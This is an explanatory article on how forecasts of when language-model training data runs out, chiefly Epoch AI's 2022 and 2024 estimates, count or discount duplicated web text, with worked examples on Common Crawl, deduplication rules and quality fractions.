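# How forecasts of training-data exhaustion adjust the stock of web text for duplication

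## Why does an exhaustion date depend on how duplicates are counted?

Much of the text that large language models learn from comes from the public web. Developers have trained each generation of models on far more text than the last, while the supply of text that people write and publish grows slowly. Several researchers have therefore tried to forecast the exhaustion date, the year in which a single training run would use the whole supply. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published one such forecast in 2022. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised it in *Will we run out of data?* and arrived at a median date of 2028.

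Much of the text on the web repeats other web text. A forecaster who counts every copy gets a larger supply, and therefore a later exhaustion date, than one who counts each text once. How much later depends on what qualifies as a copy, and researchers use several definitions.

### How a forecast arrives at a date

Forecasters measure text in tokens, the units that a language model reads. Epoch AI counts one token as about 0.8 English words, so a 400-word news story is about 500 tokens.

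The forecast compares two quantities. One is the stock, meaning all the public text available for training. The other is the dataset size, the number of tokens in a model's training set. Villalobos and colleagues keep dataset size apart from the number of tokens a model sees during training, which is larger whenever the developer runs through the dataset more than once. (A full pass is an epoch, with a small e.)

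Training datasets are growing much faster than the stock of text. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the stock grows by between 0% and 10% a year, and they estimate that dataset sizes have grown by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 2.4. The forecast exhaustion date is the year in which dataset size catches up with the stock.

Because datasets grow so much faster than the stock of web text, the stock's growth rate has little effect on the exhaustion date. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that doubling that rate from 10% to 20% a year for a decade would add only 0.4 orders of magnitude to the stock, about as much as dataset size grows in one year. The starting level of the stock matters much more. If a forecaster gets it wrong by a factor of 2.4, the date is off by roughly a year, and a wrong allowance for duplicates can produce an error of that size.

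Much of the evidence on the stock of web text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that has collected web pages since 2008 and makes its archive available for free. It releases a new crawl, or snapshot, about once a month. The November 2026 snapshot contains 2.2 billion pages. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of the archive.

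A snapshot is a sample of the web, and adding snapshots together does not give the web's size. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's 2.10 billion pages included 479 million addresses the crawler had never visited. Nearly all the rest, over three-quarters of the total, came from addresses it had already visited.

### Where the copies come from

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented language models, attributes the duplication in Common Crawl to repeated crawls of the same site, near-copies of a document on different pages, and boilerplate. Duplicates also arise when one page has several addresses, according to work on web crawling.

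Repeated crawling is the simplest case. If a crawler captures a town library's opening-hours page in March and again in April, and the page hasn't changed, the archive holds the same 300 tokens twice. Replying to Kim (2023) in *Question about the process of crawling*, Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl put revisits at about 60% of the page captures in recent crawls. He added that Common Crawl keeps every capture, even exact duplicates. However, its crawler visits unchanging pages less and less often and concentrates on new pages and those that change frequently (Common Crawl, 2026). The repeat captures are therefore probably skewed towards pages that have changed a little, such as a newspaper's front page with one new headline.

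A page can also have several addresses. A shoe shop, for example, might show the same forty boots at one address sorted by price and at another sorted by size. Google's *What is canonicalization* lists other causes: mobile and desktop versions, separate American and British addresses, secure and insecure versions, and a demo site accidentally left open to crawlers. Bar-Yossef, Keidar and Schonfeld's *Do Not Crawl in the DUST* (short for "different URLs with similar text") develops rules for recognising such variants from the addresses alone. On one small news site, those rules would have cut the number of addresses fetched by 26%. The copies often differ slightly because counters, dates and advertisements change between fetches.

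Some older snapshots contained many repeated addresses. After Thompson (2017) asked about the April 2014 snapshot in *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, another member, Tom Morris, checked a 1% sample of its addresses. About 35% of the captures repeated an address. When Morris ignored everything after the question mark in each address, where sites put settings such as the sort order, the number of distinct addresses fell by a further 30%. Not all of that 30% is duplication, because on some sites the part after the question mark determines which article appears.

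Sites also copy text from one another. For example, fifty local newspapers might run the same news agency report of a bridge closure under different headlines. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in two datasets of news text, including a pair of stories that differed only in their opening words. In C4, a dataset that Google made from one Common Crawl snapshot, computers produced much of the near-duplicate text by filling in templates. Two travel pages, for example, used the same sentences to advertise different flights.

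Boilerplate repeats across pages that are otherwise different. If a retailer puts the same 80-word returns policy under each of 20,000 products, the policy adds 2 million tokens to a raw count, but only 100 of them are distinct. Lee and colleagues found a more extreme case in C4, where one 61-word passage about wedding decoration appears 61,036 times.

### Rules for what is a duplicate

A forecaster or dataset builder has to turn all this into a rule that software can apply. The usual candidates, roughly from lenient to strict, are these:

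- Same address: two captures are duplicates if they come from the same web address.
- Identical text: two documents are duplicates if their text matches character for character.
- Near-duplicate document: two documents are duplicates if their texts overlap by more than a chosen threshold, even though they are not identical.
- Repeated passage: any stretch of text above a set length, often 50 tokens, is a duplicate wherever it recurs, whatever surrounds it.
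- Same meaning: two documents are duplicates if they give the same content in different words, as two reporters' accounts of one football match might.

The order is only rough. In the figures that Thompson quoted for April 2014, the snapshot held 2.64 billion captures from 1.72 billion distinct addresses, with an estimated 2.25 billion distinct contents. By the same-address rule 35% of the captures were duplicates, and by the identical-content rule only 15%, so the rule at the lenient end of the list removed more than twice as much. A time stamp on the page is enough to cause this, because it makes two captures of one address differ. (The month was a bad one. By 2017 repeats of an address within a snapshot were down to 1–2%.)

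Even the number of exact duplicates depends on what is compared. Common Crawl computes a digest, a short string that is the same only for identical input, from the raw page, including its hidden code. When Common Crawl compared its monthly snapshots by digest, the overlaps were about as small as the estimate's 1% error. *Olmo 3* first extracted the readable text and then looked for exact copies in it. If a site changes only a line of hidden code, the page counts as new by Common Crawl's digest but as a copy when the extracted text is compared.

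Rules that compare whole documents also leave repeated passages behind. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a dataset made by further cleaning an already deduplicated one, gives two reasons. The passage may be too small a part of its document to push the overlap past the threshold, or one document may contain sections from several others. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that models trained on deduplicated versions of C4 still reproduced the most frequent passages, those with 408 or more copies in the original, at a raised rate. The paper suggests this is because no single clean-up is exhaustive when there are "different and valid definitions of duplicates".

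Any of these rules can be applied to a narrow or a wide body of text, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of rule. Per-snapshot deduplication removes duplicates only within each snapshot, while global deduplication removes them across all snapshots. If the library's opening hours stay the same for a year of monthly crawls, the per-snapshot method keeps twelve copies and the global method keeps one.

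Forecasters want to remove text that a model would learn nothing further from, but none of the rules tests for that, so the strictest rule is not necessarily the most correct. Lee and colleagues point out a drawback of strict rules. Writers often repeat a quotation's attribution along with the quotation, so removing repeated passages could remove just the attribution.

### From pages to an effective stock

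The steps from a count of pages to a usable stock form a single chain of multiplications:

S_eff = pages × tokens per page × (1 − d) × q × e

The raw stock is the number of pages times the number of tokens per page. The duplicate fraction, d, is the share of tokens that a stated deduplication rule would remove, so the unique stock is the raw stock times (1 − d). The quality fraction, q, is the share of tokens good enough to train on. The factor e is the gain from training for several epochs. It is 2 if repeated passes over a dataset are worth as much as one pass over a dataset twice the size. The effective stock, S_eff, is the raw stock times (1 − d), q and e.

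Suppose an invented web has 200 billion pages with 1,000 tokens each, q is 0.25, and e is 2. Suppose also that the largest training dataset today has 10 trillion tokens (10T) and doubles every year. For simplicity, the stock does not grow.

| | Lenient rule, d = 0.2 | Strict rule, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw stock | 200T | 200T |
| Unique stock | 160T | 40T |
| After the quality fraction | 40T | 10T |
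| Effective stock | 80T | 20T |
| Years until dataset size reaches it | 3 | 1 |

The web is the same in both columns, and so is the demand for text. The rule alone moves the date by two years.

The unique stock is proportional to 1 − d, so a given change in d matters more when d is already high. Raising d from 0.1 to 0.2 shrinks the stock by a ninth. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the stock, which in this example brings the date forward by a year. The choice between two strict rules for counting duplicates can therefore move the date more than the choice between two lenient ones.

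### Three questions to ask of any forecast

A forecast's adjustment for duplicates, d, means little without the rule used to identify duplicates and the scope over which it was applied. Some forecasts may give no value for d but still include an adjustment, because their page count or quality fraction came from a source that had already removed duplicates of some kind.

The exhaustion date depends on when duplicates are removed, because a page count from a search engine may already leave out some copies. Google, for instance, clusters pages with the same or very similar main content and picks one address to represent them. If the count covers only these representatives, multiplying it by (1 − d), where d is the fraction of duplicates, to remove the same copies subtracts them twice. If the count covers every address, leaving out that factor overstates the stock.

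The order of deduplication and quality filtering matters too. *Olmo 3* filtered first, which cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. Its 75% removal rate therefore applies to filtered English text, and the rate for the unfiltered web could be higher or lower. Multiplying a d from one stage by a q from another is accurate only if good and bad text are duplicated at the same rate. There is some reason to doubt this, because *Olmo 3* cites earlier work in which a high number of copies was a weak sign of quality. If half of a 100T stock is duplicate and a quarter is good, multiplying gives 12.5T of good unique text. But if 80% of the good text is duplicate, the correct figure is 5T.

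An exhaustion date depends on whether the forecast counts dataset size by the same rule as the stock. Developers usually report how many tokens they trained on, and that total can include deliberate repetition. For example, the main training mix for Olmo 3 has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 152 billion come from a collection of mathematical web pages that holds only 34.1 billion, so each page appears between four and five times on average. Code from GitHub appears about three times. Comparing such a total with a stock of unique text overstates demand and makes the date too early. The date will be too late if the training sets are strictly deduplicated but the stock still contains copies.

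## What did Epoch AI's 2022 estimate assume about repeated text?

Epoch AI published its first forecast in November 2022, in a summary on its website. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and "low-quality" text between 2030 and 2050. "General stock" is a better name for the low-quality stock, because it covers all recorded language, including good text.

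Epoch AI's 2022 forecast adjusts for duplicated web text in only one place. Its estimate of the general stock combines five models, and one of them halves its total because the crawler had already visited about half of the addresses. This halving makes almost no difference to the result. The estimate of the high-quality stock doesn't adjust for web duplicates.

### Unique data on one side only

In the full paper, Villalobos and colleagues define dataset size as the number of unique datapoints on which a model trains. For text, the datapoints are words. "Unique" is best read as meaning that each word in the dataset counts once, however many times the model trains on it, because a dataset of a trillion words can't contain a trillion different words. Under this definition, a news agency story that appears fifty times in the dataset is still counted fifty times, unless whoever built the dataset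 removed the copies.

Each of the five models of the text stock in Epoch AI's 2022 estimate counts how many words people have produced or published. Four of them do not subtract repeated text, so the forecast exhaustion date is too late if developers deduplicate their training sets.

### Five models of the general stock

The medians are very far apart. The highest is about 1,500 times the lowest.

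| Model | What it multiplies or adds up | Median stock, in words | Deduction for repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | People, words per day, share that a device records | 146,000T | None |
| Internet users | Internet users, words each uploads in a year | 2,000T | None |
| Popular platforms | YouTube, Twitter and blogs, scaled up to the whole internet | 440T | None |
| Indexed websites | Pages in search engines, words per page | 220T | None |
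| Common Crawl | New plain text in each year's crawls | 96T | Half |

For recorded speech, Villalobos and colleagues assume that a person says or writes 5,000 to 20,000 words a day and that 0.5% to 50% of those words pass through a digital device. This stock includes phone calls and video meetings, so much of it is neither public nor written down. For internet users, they assume that each person produces 10,000 to 100,000 words a year. Five ten-word text messages a day would alone come to almost 20,000 words a year.

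The lack of a deduction for repeated text matters less in these two models than it seems to, because they count what people type. That count doesn't change if a travel site generates 10,000 pages from one template or a crawler visits a page twelve times. Pasted and forwarded text could still inflate it.

The platform model starts from 500 hours of YouTube video uploaded per minute, 500 million tweets per day and 7.5 million blog posts per day. Villalobos and colleagues subtract nothing for reposted tweets or re-uploaded videos. They then assume that these three sources make up between 5% and 40% of the internet, so they multiply the total by between 2.5 and 20. Removing half the total as duplicates would be a small change compared with that eightfold range.

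The indexed-websites model is the most exposed to duplication because it counts pages as they appear on the web, including repeated text such as returns policies and copied news stories. Its page count is based on estimates of search engine index sizes, so the search engines may already have removed some copies. Villalobos and colleagues estimate 10T to 1,000T words from rough inputs of "tens of billions" of pages with 500 to 50,000 words each. Both ends of that range imply about 20 billion pages, so the hundredfold spread comes entirely from the assumed page length. That spread is larger than the effect of even a duplicate fraction of 0.9, which would lower the estimate tenfold.

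### "Half is new"

For the Common Crawl model, Villalobos and colleagues note that the crawler had not previously visited about half of the addresses in each monthly crawl. They therefore assume that about half of the plain text is new.

Their other inputs are 5 to 10 terabytes (TB) of compressed text per crawl, a compressed size of 30% to 85% of the original, and 200 million words per gigabyte. With the midpoints of the ranges and twelve crawls a year, the calculation runs:

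12 × 7.5 TB ÷ 0.575 ≈ 157 TB of text a year

157 TB × ½ × 200 million words per gigabyte ≈ 16T words a year

The paper gives 160 TB as the yearly amount of *new* text, but that figure matches the total before the halving. The final result of 8.3T to 44T words a year does seem to include the halving, because the lowest and highest inputs give 7T to 40T with it and 14T to 80T without it. The median stock of 96T words equals six years at 16T a year.

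Half is slightly high even for the share of addresses that are new. In the crawl that Villalobos and colleagues cite as an example, 1.4 billion of the 3.1 billion pages, or 45%, had new addresses, according to Common Crawl's *June/July 2022 crawl archive now available* (2022). Common Crawl announced both numbers for 24 crawls between September 2019 and August 2022. The share of new addresses in those crawls ranged from 31% to 55% and averaged 42%, and only four crawls exceeded half.

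The share is lower still over the whole archive. In the lecture slides *Common Crawl* (2023), Nagel counted 240 billion page captures from 70 billion distinct addresses, or 29%. *CCAligned* (2019), which describes a collection of matching web pages in different languages, reports a bigger reduction. After 68 snapshots were combined and their addresses standardized, keeping only the longest document for each address cut 169.4 billion documents to 29.6 billion, or 17% of the original number.

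Two of the other inputs are off by as much as the whole deduction for repeats. The calculation assumes twelve crawls a year, but Common Crawl's announcements list nine for 2020, nine for 2021 and six for 2022. Each crawl probably also held more text than the 13 TB the calculation implies. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) found 20 to 30 TB of uncompressed text per snapshot in *CCNet*, a description of software for turning Common Crawl into training data. The two errors largely cancel, since six crawls of 25 TB each would hold 150 TB, close to the original 157.

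### Why a new address need not carry new text

Counting addresses is a convenient substitute for counting text because it is much easier. In *Unique URL count estimate (or duplication percentage) in Common Crawl Archive?*, Szamrej (2014) asked Common Crawl's mailing list how much of a crawl was unique. Stephen Merity, Common Crawl's data scientist, asked whether the question was about addresses or content. Merity expected repeated addresses to be fairly trivial to find, but called repeated content "a far more involved question".

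The substitute can fail because a new address may carry old text, as when a shop's page appears under a second sort order, or because a page that is new as a whole may consist mostly of old parts. Wenzek and colleagues looked for paragraphs that recur across different pages of one snapshot and found that they make up 70% of the text. Before comparing paragraphs, they put everything in lower case, removed punctuation and accents, and replaced every number with a placeholder, so "Open 9 to 5" and "open 8 to 6" count as the same paragraph. Much of the repeated text they removed was menus, cookie warnings and contact details.

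The share they removed also depended on how widely they searched. Wenzek and colleagues split the February 2019 snapshot into 1,600 parts. When they compared one part only with itself, 42% of its characters remained, but only 28% remained when they compared it with 100 parts. A new page on a familiar site may therefore add a 300-word article and repeat 700 words of surrounding material, while the half-is-new rule counts all 1,000 words.

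An old address may also carry new text. A newspaper's front page keeps the same address for years but changes every hour, and the 2022 rule counts every later capture of it as a repeat. Common Crawl's digests of the raw pages hardly overlap between snapshots, so by that measure nearly all the text in each crawl is new.

Common Crawl adds about 31T words a year if all the text counts as new, but just under 5T if half is new and 70% of that half consists of repeated paragraphs. The second figure assumes that pages at new addresses repeat paragraphs as often as other pages do, which nobody seems to have measured. Over six years, the totals are about 190T and 28T words, compared with 96T in the forecast.

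### Why the assumption barely affects the total

Villalobos and colleagues combine the five models into one estimate, with a median of 740T words and a 90% interval from about 70T to about 70,000T. They do not state how they combined the models, but the Common Crawl assumption has little influence under either of two common methods.

One method is to draw random values from all five models, pool them and take the median, which was 740T words. Six years at 8.3T to 44T words a year come to between 50T and 260T. Without the halving, those values would double to between 100T and 530T, still below the median. A stricter rule would lower the original values. Either change would leave about as many values on each side of the median as before, so the median would hardly move.

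The other method takes the geometric mean, which multiplies the five estimates together and takes the fifth root. Doubling one estimate raises the result by 15%, and removing a further 70% of the Common Crawl text lowers it by 21%. Both changes are small compared with the interval, whose upper bound is a thousand times its lower bound.

The lower end of the interval is more sensitive to the rule for duplicates. At about 70 trillion words, it falls within the range of the Common Crawl model and below the medians of all the others. If the interval comes from pooling the models, a stricter rule would reduce that lower end and make early exhaustion dates somewhat more likely, with almost no effect on the median.

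The bigger problem is which models belong in the total. The median estimate for recorded speech is 200 times the combined median, so whether to include it matters far more than whether half of a crawl is new text. Recorded speech also includes private phone calls that no developer could collect.

### The high-quality stock

The median estimate of the high-quality stock is 9 trillion words, about an eightieth of the general stock. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number of words in digital books, scientific papers and public code and then scaled up, rather than filtering the web.

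For papers, Villalobos and colleagues took an estimate of 114 million English articles on the web in 2014, added 50% for growth since then, and multiplied by 6,000 words per article. They settled on a range of 0.6 to 1 trillion words. For books, they averaged an estimate based on yearly publishing with one based on existing collections, and arrived at 0.62 to 1.8 trillion words. The collections were 12 million e-books on Amazon and 20 million books at the Internet Archive, a digital library. Many titles are presumably in both, and they did not subtract the overlap, but their range of 10 to 30 million books is wide enough to cover it.

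For code, Villalobos and colleagues did correct for repetition. Programmers usually store a project together with its earlier versions, so its stored size includes a lot of old material. In DeepMind's training dataset MassiveText, the projects took up 3.1 TB and the source code itself 844 GB, from which Villalobos and colleagues concluded that about a quarter of the stored volume is source code. A quarter of GitHub's estimated 21 to 65 TB comes to between 1 trillion and 3.3 trillion words at their conversion rate, and they give a wider range of 0.32 trillion to 4.2 trillion. The correction covers only stored history, so if thirty programmers each publish a copy of the same project, all thirty copies are still counted.

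The last step adds web text. Books, papers and code made up 30% to 50% of the high-quality text in the training datasets of the time, and Villalobos and colleagues assumed the same share for the whole stock. At 40%, for example, a stock of 9T words would contain 3.6T words of books, papers and code and 5.4T words of other text, much of it from selected web pages.

The size of the web part therefore depends on the mix of sources that dataset builders had used, not on how much good text the web contains or how much of that text is duplicate. The high-quality stock would be 9T words whether the duplicate fraction of the web was 0.2 or 0.8. Duplication could have an indirect effect, since a builder who removes more copies has less web text to mix in, but the paper does not model this.

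### A photo counts once, a pasted joke ten times

Villalobos and colleagues also forecast when developers would run out of images, and made a much larger allowance for repeats. They estimated that people share 5 to 20 billion pictures a day on Instagram, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Facebook. They divided this by 5 to 15, the number of times users might share a single image on average, which left 170 billion to 1 trillion images a year. They made a smaller allowance for video by counting one image per second and leaving out footage such as still backgrounds.

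The estimate assumes that duplicates make up 50% of Common Crawl, 75% of code and between 80% and 93% of shared images, but none of the text on social platforms. It would therefore count a photo shared by ten people about once, but count the same joke posted by ten people ten times. The paper gives no reason for the difference. The text models were already so uncertain that correcting for duplicates would have changed little.

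### The dates

Villalobos and colleagues compared each stock with two projections of dataset size. The historical projection extends the past growth of training sets. The compute projection estimates how much data would make the best use of the computing power that developers are likely to have. The table gives the median exhaustion dates in decimal years, with 90% intervals.

| Stock | Historical projection | Compute projection |
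|---|---|---|
| General ("low-quality") text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.6 to 2025.8) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032 to 2049.8) |

For general text, the choice of projection moves the date by eight years, far more than any treatment of duplicates in the Common Crawl model could. The narrow intervals for the high-quality dates reflect only the uncertainty included in the model, not the possibility that the scaling-up step was wrong and the web held much more usable text than the recipes implied.

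Villalobos and colleagues did not treat the dates as predictions of when progress would stop. In their summary, they called their assumption that current trends would continue "unrealistic" and put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the scaling of models by 2040 at about 20%. They took that figure from a poll of some Epoch AI staff. In June 2024, they replaced the 2022 text forecasts with a new estimate that draws its stock directly from the web.

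## Where does Epoch AI's 2024 estimate remove duplicates?

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast accounts for duplicates mainly in its page count. Villalobos and colleagues count each web address once, however often a crawler has visited it. They take their main page count from Google, which may already have left out some copies. They do not compare the text of different pages.

The quality adjustment makes it unclear whether the estimate accounts for duplicates. Epoch AI multiplies the stock by a quality fraction of 10% to 40%, which it describes as the usable share of "deduplicated web data", but that stock still contains copies. Either the 10% to 40% range already allows for those copies, or the calculation lacks a factor of (1 − d), where d is the duplicated share of the stock, and the effective stock is too high.

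### What "unique" means in the stock equation

Villalobos and colleagues calculate the raw stock in year y as follows:

S(y) = N × B × T × (1 + g)^(y − y₀)

N is the number of unique pages in the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. B is the average number of bytes of plain text on a page, T is the number of tokens per byte, and g is the yearly growth of the total after the base year y₀.

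| | Central value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 to 1,200 billion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 bytes |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Raw stock in 2024 | 510T tokens | 130T to 2,100T tokens |

Multiplying the central values gives about 440T tokens. The published median is 510T and comes from a simulation that draws each input at random from its range. The difference is probably mostly because the multiplication uses a central value of 4 bytes, while the midpoint of the range of 2 to 5 bytes is about 3.2 on a logarithmic scale.

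The only allowance for duplicates in the equation is the word "unique" in the definition of N. A second estimate, for the Common Crawl archive alone, shows what the word means in practice. Villalobos and colleagues put that stock at 130T tokens and the number of unique addresses in the archive at 75 billion:

75 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 131T

The result is 105T at 5 bytes per token and 263T at 2 bytes, close to the published interval of 100T to 260T. The 130T is therefore the number of addresses times the average page length, with nothing subtracted for repeated text. The paper compares Google's index directly with the 75 billion addresses and describes the index as about four times as large, so "unique web pages" in the equation are also best read as distinct addresses.

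The paper also gives Common Crawl's size as over 250 billion web pages. This happens to match the estimate for Google's index, but the Common Crawl figure counts captures, including repeat visits to the same address. Applying the same-address rule across all snapshots reduces the total by 70%, to 75 billion addresses.

Like the half-is-new rule of 2022, an address count misses text added to existing pages and includes old text that appears at a new address. For example, if a site moves to a new domain name, its old and new addresses both count in an archive that goes back to 2008. Villalobos and colleagues mention such moves when they discuss broken links, which they use to help explain why Google's index doesn't seem to grow. In the studies they cite, 2% to 16% of links break each year, but they don't correct the page count.

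The assumed average page length of 1,750 tokens also includes repeated text, because it is based on the plain text of Common Crawl pages, including menus and cookie notices. For comparison, Villalobos and colleagues ran several tokenizers on 1,000 random pages from RefinedWeb, a dataset that Penedo and colleagues made in 2023 by filtering and deduplicating Common Crawl. Those pages averaged 645 tokens with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

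Some of that gap may be boilerplate left out of RefinedWeb. Some may come from differences in which pages were kept, or from text in other languages taking up more bytes. At 645 tokens per page, Google's 250 billion pages would hold about 160T tokens instead of 440T.

### From search results to a page count

Outsiders can't count the pages in Google's index, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number from search result counts, using a method that van den Bosch and colleagues published in 2016. Suppose one web document in a thousand contains the word "harbour". If Google reports 250 million results for "harbour", its index should hold about 250 billion pages.

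Epoch AI measured how often words appear in RefinedWeb, chose 100 words ranging from common to rare, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and looked up the number of Google results for each. The 100 resulting estimates had a median of 250 billion pages and a mean of 330 billion.

Villalobos and colleagues took their result counts from Google's API. Google's ordinary search page reports about half as many results for the same words, which would have given about 125 billion pages. A duplicate fraction of 0.5 would also halve the stock.

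Basing a page count on word frequencies from RefinedWeb, which is deduplicated, does not by itself remove duplicates from the count. Suppose every distinct page in Google's index had exactly one extra copy, and Google counted both. The number of results for every word would double, while the frequencies in RefinedWeb would stay the same, so the estimate would include all the copies.

If some kinds of page have more copies than others, the estimate depends on which word is used. For example, an index of 100 pages might contain 60 news articles that appear once each and ten shop pages that each appear at four addresses. A deduplicated sample of this index would have 70 pages.

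- "Basket" is on every shop page. It gets 40 results and appears in 10 of the 70 sample pages, so the estimate is 40 ÷ (10/70) = 280 pages.
- "Yesterday" is in half of the articles. It gets 30 results and appears in 30 of the 70 sample pages, so the estimate is 30 ÷ (30/70) = 70 pages.

The estimate from each word equals the number of distinct pages multiplied by the average number of times that pages containing the word appear in the index. Averaging over 100 words reduces the errors from uneven copying, but they may not cancel out. Uneven copying may account for part of the spread between 100 billion and 1,200 billion pages.

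Villalobos and colleagues checked whether changes in language over time could distort the count. Word frequencies from web samples taken between 2013 and 2021 gave estimates within 10% of each other. They report no similar check for duplication.

### Copies that Google has already left out

Google groups near-identical pages under one representative address, so its result counts may already leave out many close copies. The number of copies missing from the 250 billion pages is unknown, and Villalobos and colleagues don't estimate it.

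Google also leaves some crawled pages out of its index because it considers their quality too low, so the 250 billion pages have already gone through some quality filtering.

Both points make it risky to correct the 510T with a duplicate fraction measured on Common Crawl. Such a fraction often includes repeat visits to the same address, which the 2024 estimate has already removed. For example, deduplication for Olmo 3 removed 75% of its filtered English documents. If that rate held for the whole archive, the 250 billion captures would contain 62.5 billion distinct documents, only 17% fewer than the 75 billion addresses.

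This 17% is a minimum. Some of the 62.5 billion documents would be successive versions of the same page, such as twelve monthly front pages of a newspaper, and the address count includes only one of them. The distinct documents would then cover fewer addresses, so more of the 75 billion addresses would hold copies. Even so, the example shows how far a d of 0.75 could overcorrect.

### Where the 10% to 40% comes from

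Villalobos and colleagues base the quality range on two pieces of evidence. The first is that filtering reduced the web data in RefinedWeb by around 30%. They cite this figure separately from deduplication, so it doesn't account for duplicates. Removing 30% would also leave 70% of the text, far above the top of their range.

The other evidence is an experiment on how much of a web dataset a model needs. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) split a sample of Common Crawl into stretches of 2,048 tokens and scored each by its perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts the text well. They trained new models on the lowest, middle or highest part of the ranking. The best of their small models was trained on the middle 50%, and its perplexity on unseen text was 0.97% lower than that of a model trained on all the data. Training on only the middle 30% lowered perplexity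 by 0.80%.

Villalobos and colleagues conclude from this, in a footnote, that the best result used 10% of the original crawl. They say ordinary filtering first cut the crawl to 20% of its size, and pruning then removed half of what remained.

The 20% figure is a misreading. Marion and colleagues reduced their data to "about 20% of the full snapshot" by taking a random sample, because training a new model for every variant was expensive. Since the sample was random, its size doesn't measure how much of the text is good. If the lower end of the range was based on the footnote, the experiment doesn't support that end.

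The "full snapshot" presumably refers to text that remained after earlier filtering, because it can't be the raw crawl either. The sample had 7.6 billion tokens, so the full snapshot had about 38 billion. A Common Crawl snapshot from the middle of 2022 had 3.1 billion pages, or more than 5 trillion tokens at 1,750 tokens per page. Marion and colleagues don't report what share of the raw crawl remained after filtering.

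It is also unclear whether this text was deduplicated, as the footnote assumes. Marion and colleagues write that their filters removed "repetitive documents", documents with many special characters, and explicit or toxic text, which they call similar to deduplication steps in earlier work. But a repetitive document may be one that contains the same line forty times, not one that exists in forty copies. Marion and colleagues give no duplicate rate.

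The pruning may nevertheless have removed some copies, though Marion and colleagues did not test this. Models did worst when trained on the most predictable text. In a separate test that ranked text by how much of it a model could reproduce, keeping the least memorised part generally worked best. A returns policy that appears on thousands of pages is likely to be both predictable and memorised.

The experiment also does not show that the discarded half was useless. The small models, with 124 million parameters, each trained on 33 billion tokens in total, so a model given half the data went through it almost nine times. In Marion and colleagues' models with 1.5 billion parameters, even removing text at random did little harm and sometimes helped. This suggests that models of that size can perform about as well with less text, whatever its quality. A developer running out of text for a far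 larger model might well want the discarded half.

### Does the range already allow for duplicates?

The midpoint of 10% to 40% on a logarithmic scale is 20%, which leaves about 100T of the 510T tokens.

Suppose first that the range allows for duplicates. The 20% is then the share of all text that remains after both deduplication and filtering, or (1 − d) × q. The footnote supports this interpretation, because it gives the 10% as a share of the original crawl. Under this interpretation, at most 80% of the text can be duplicate, and only if all the unique text is good enough to train on. If half of the text is duplicate, 40% of the unique text is good enough.

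Subtracting a duplicate share based on Common Crawl data could also remove some near-copies twice, because Google may already have left them out of its index. The effective stock would then be too low.

The paper's wording favours the other interpretation, in which the range applies to text already free of duplicates and the factor (1 − d) is missing. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a later report from 2024, also supports this interpretation. It puts the indexed web at around 500 trillion tokens "after deduplication", and its introduction describes the same stock as about 500T words of "unique text", although 500T words would be about 625T tokens. Epoch AI seems to have treated a count of unique pages as a count of unique text. If so, it would have seen no need for a further correction, even though the total still included copies at different addresses.

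The size of RefinedWeb, an English dataset, offers a rough check on both interpretations. Villalobos and colleagues give it as 5T tokens. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, which corresponds to about 58T of the archive's 130T tokens. Filtering and deduplication together therefore left about 9% of the English text.

If the 10% to 40% range includes the removal of duplicates, its midpoint is more than twice the share that RefinedWeb kept. If the range covers quality alone, a quality fraction of 20% and an overall yield of 9% imply a duplicate fraction of a little over half. This check is approximate because English pages may differ in length from other pages, RefinedWeb may not have used the whole archive, and its filtering may have been stricter than a developer short of text would choose.

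The yield is higher for FineWeb, a more recent web dataset. Epoch AI notes that its builders discarded about 85% of their tokens. They removed duplicates as well as poor text, so the remaining 15% may reflect both kinds of removal. A 15% yield would be within the range but below the midpoint.

Epoch AI's estimate probably lacks a factor for duplicates. The wording of both documents implies this, and the only figure that suggests otherwise, the 10% in the footnote, rests on a misreading. The missing factor is likely to be smaller than the duplicate fractions reported for Common Crawl captures, because the address count, and possibly Google, already removed many of the copies.

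### The effective stock

The last adjustment is for epochs. Muennighoff and Rush (2025) report that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as training on new text, and that further passes are worth less and less. From an earlier version of that work, Villalobos and colleagues took a maximum gain of between 3 and 15 times the size of the dataset. They lowered the upper end to 5, because a gain of 15 would take far more passes than the one to four that developers typically make. (Whether this gain counts repetition twice when the stock still contains copies is a separate problem.)

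The published estimates of the effective stock differ slightly. Epoch AI gives about 300T tokens in its summary of the paper, with a 90% interval of 100T to 1,000T, and describes the gain from epochs as 2 to 5 times. The paper gives about 400T for the year in which the text runs out. Both figures can be reproduced by taking the midpoints on a logarithmic scale:

510T × 0.2 × 3.2 ≈ 330T (gain of 2 to 5)

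510T × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400T (gain of 3 to 5)

Growth could also explain the difference, since 300T in 2024 would become about 365T by 2028 at 5% a year. In either case, the published numbers can be calculated from the raw stock, the quality range and the gain from epochs, without a separate factor for duplicates. Epoch AI later used a fivefold quality penalty and a fivefold gain from epochs, which cancel out, so its median stayed at about 500T.

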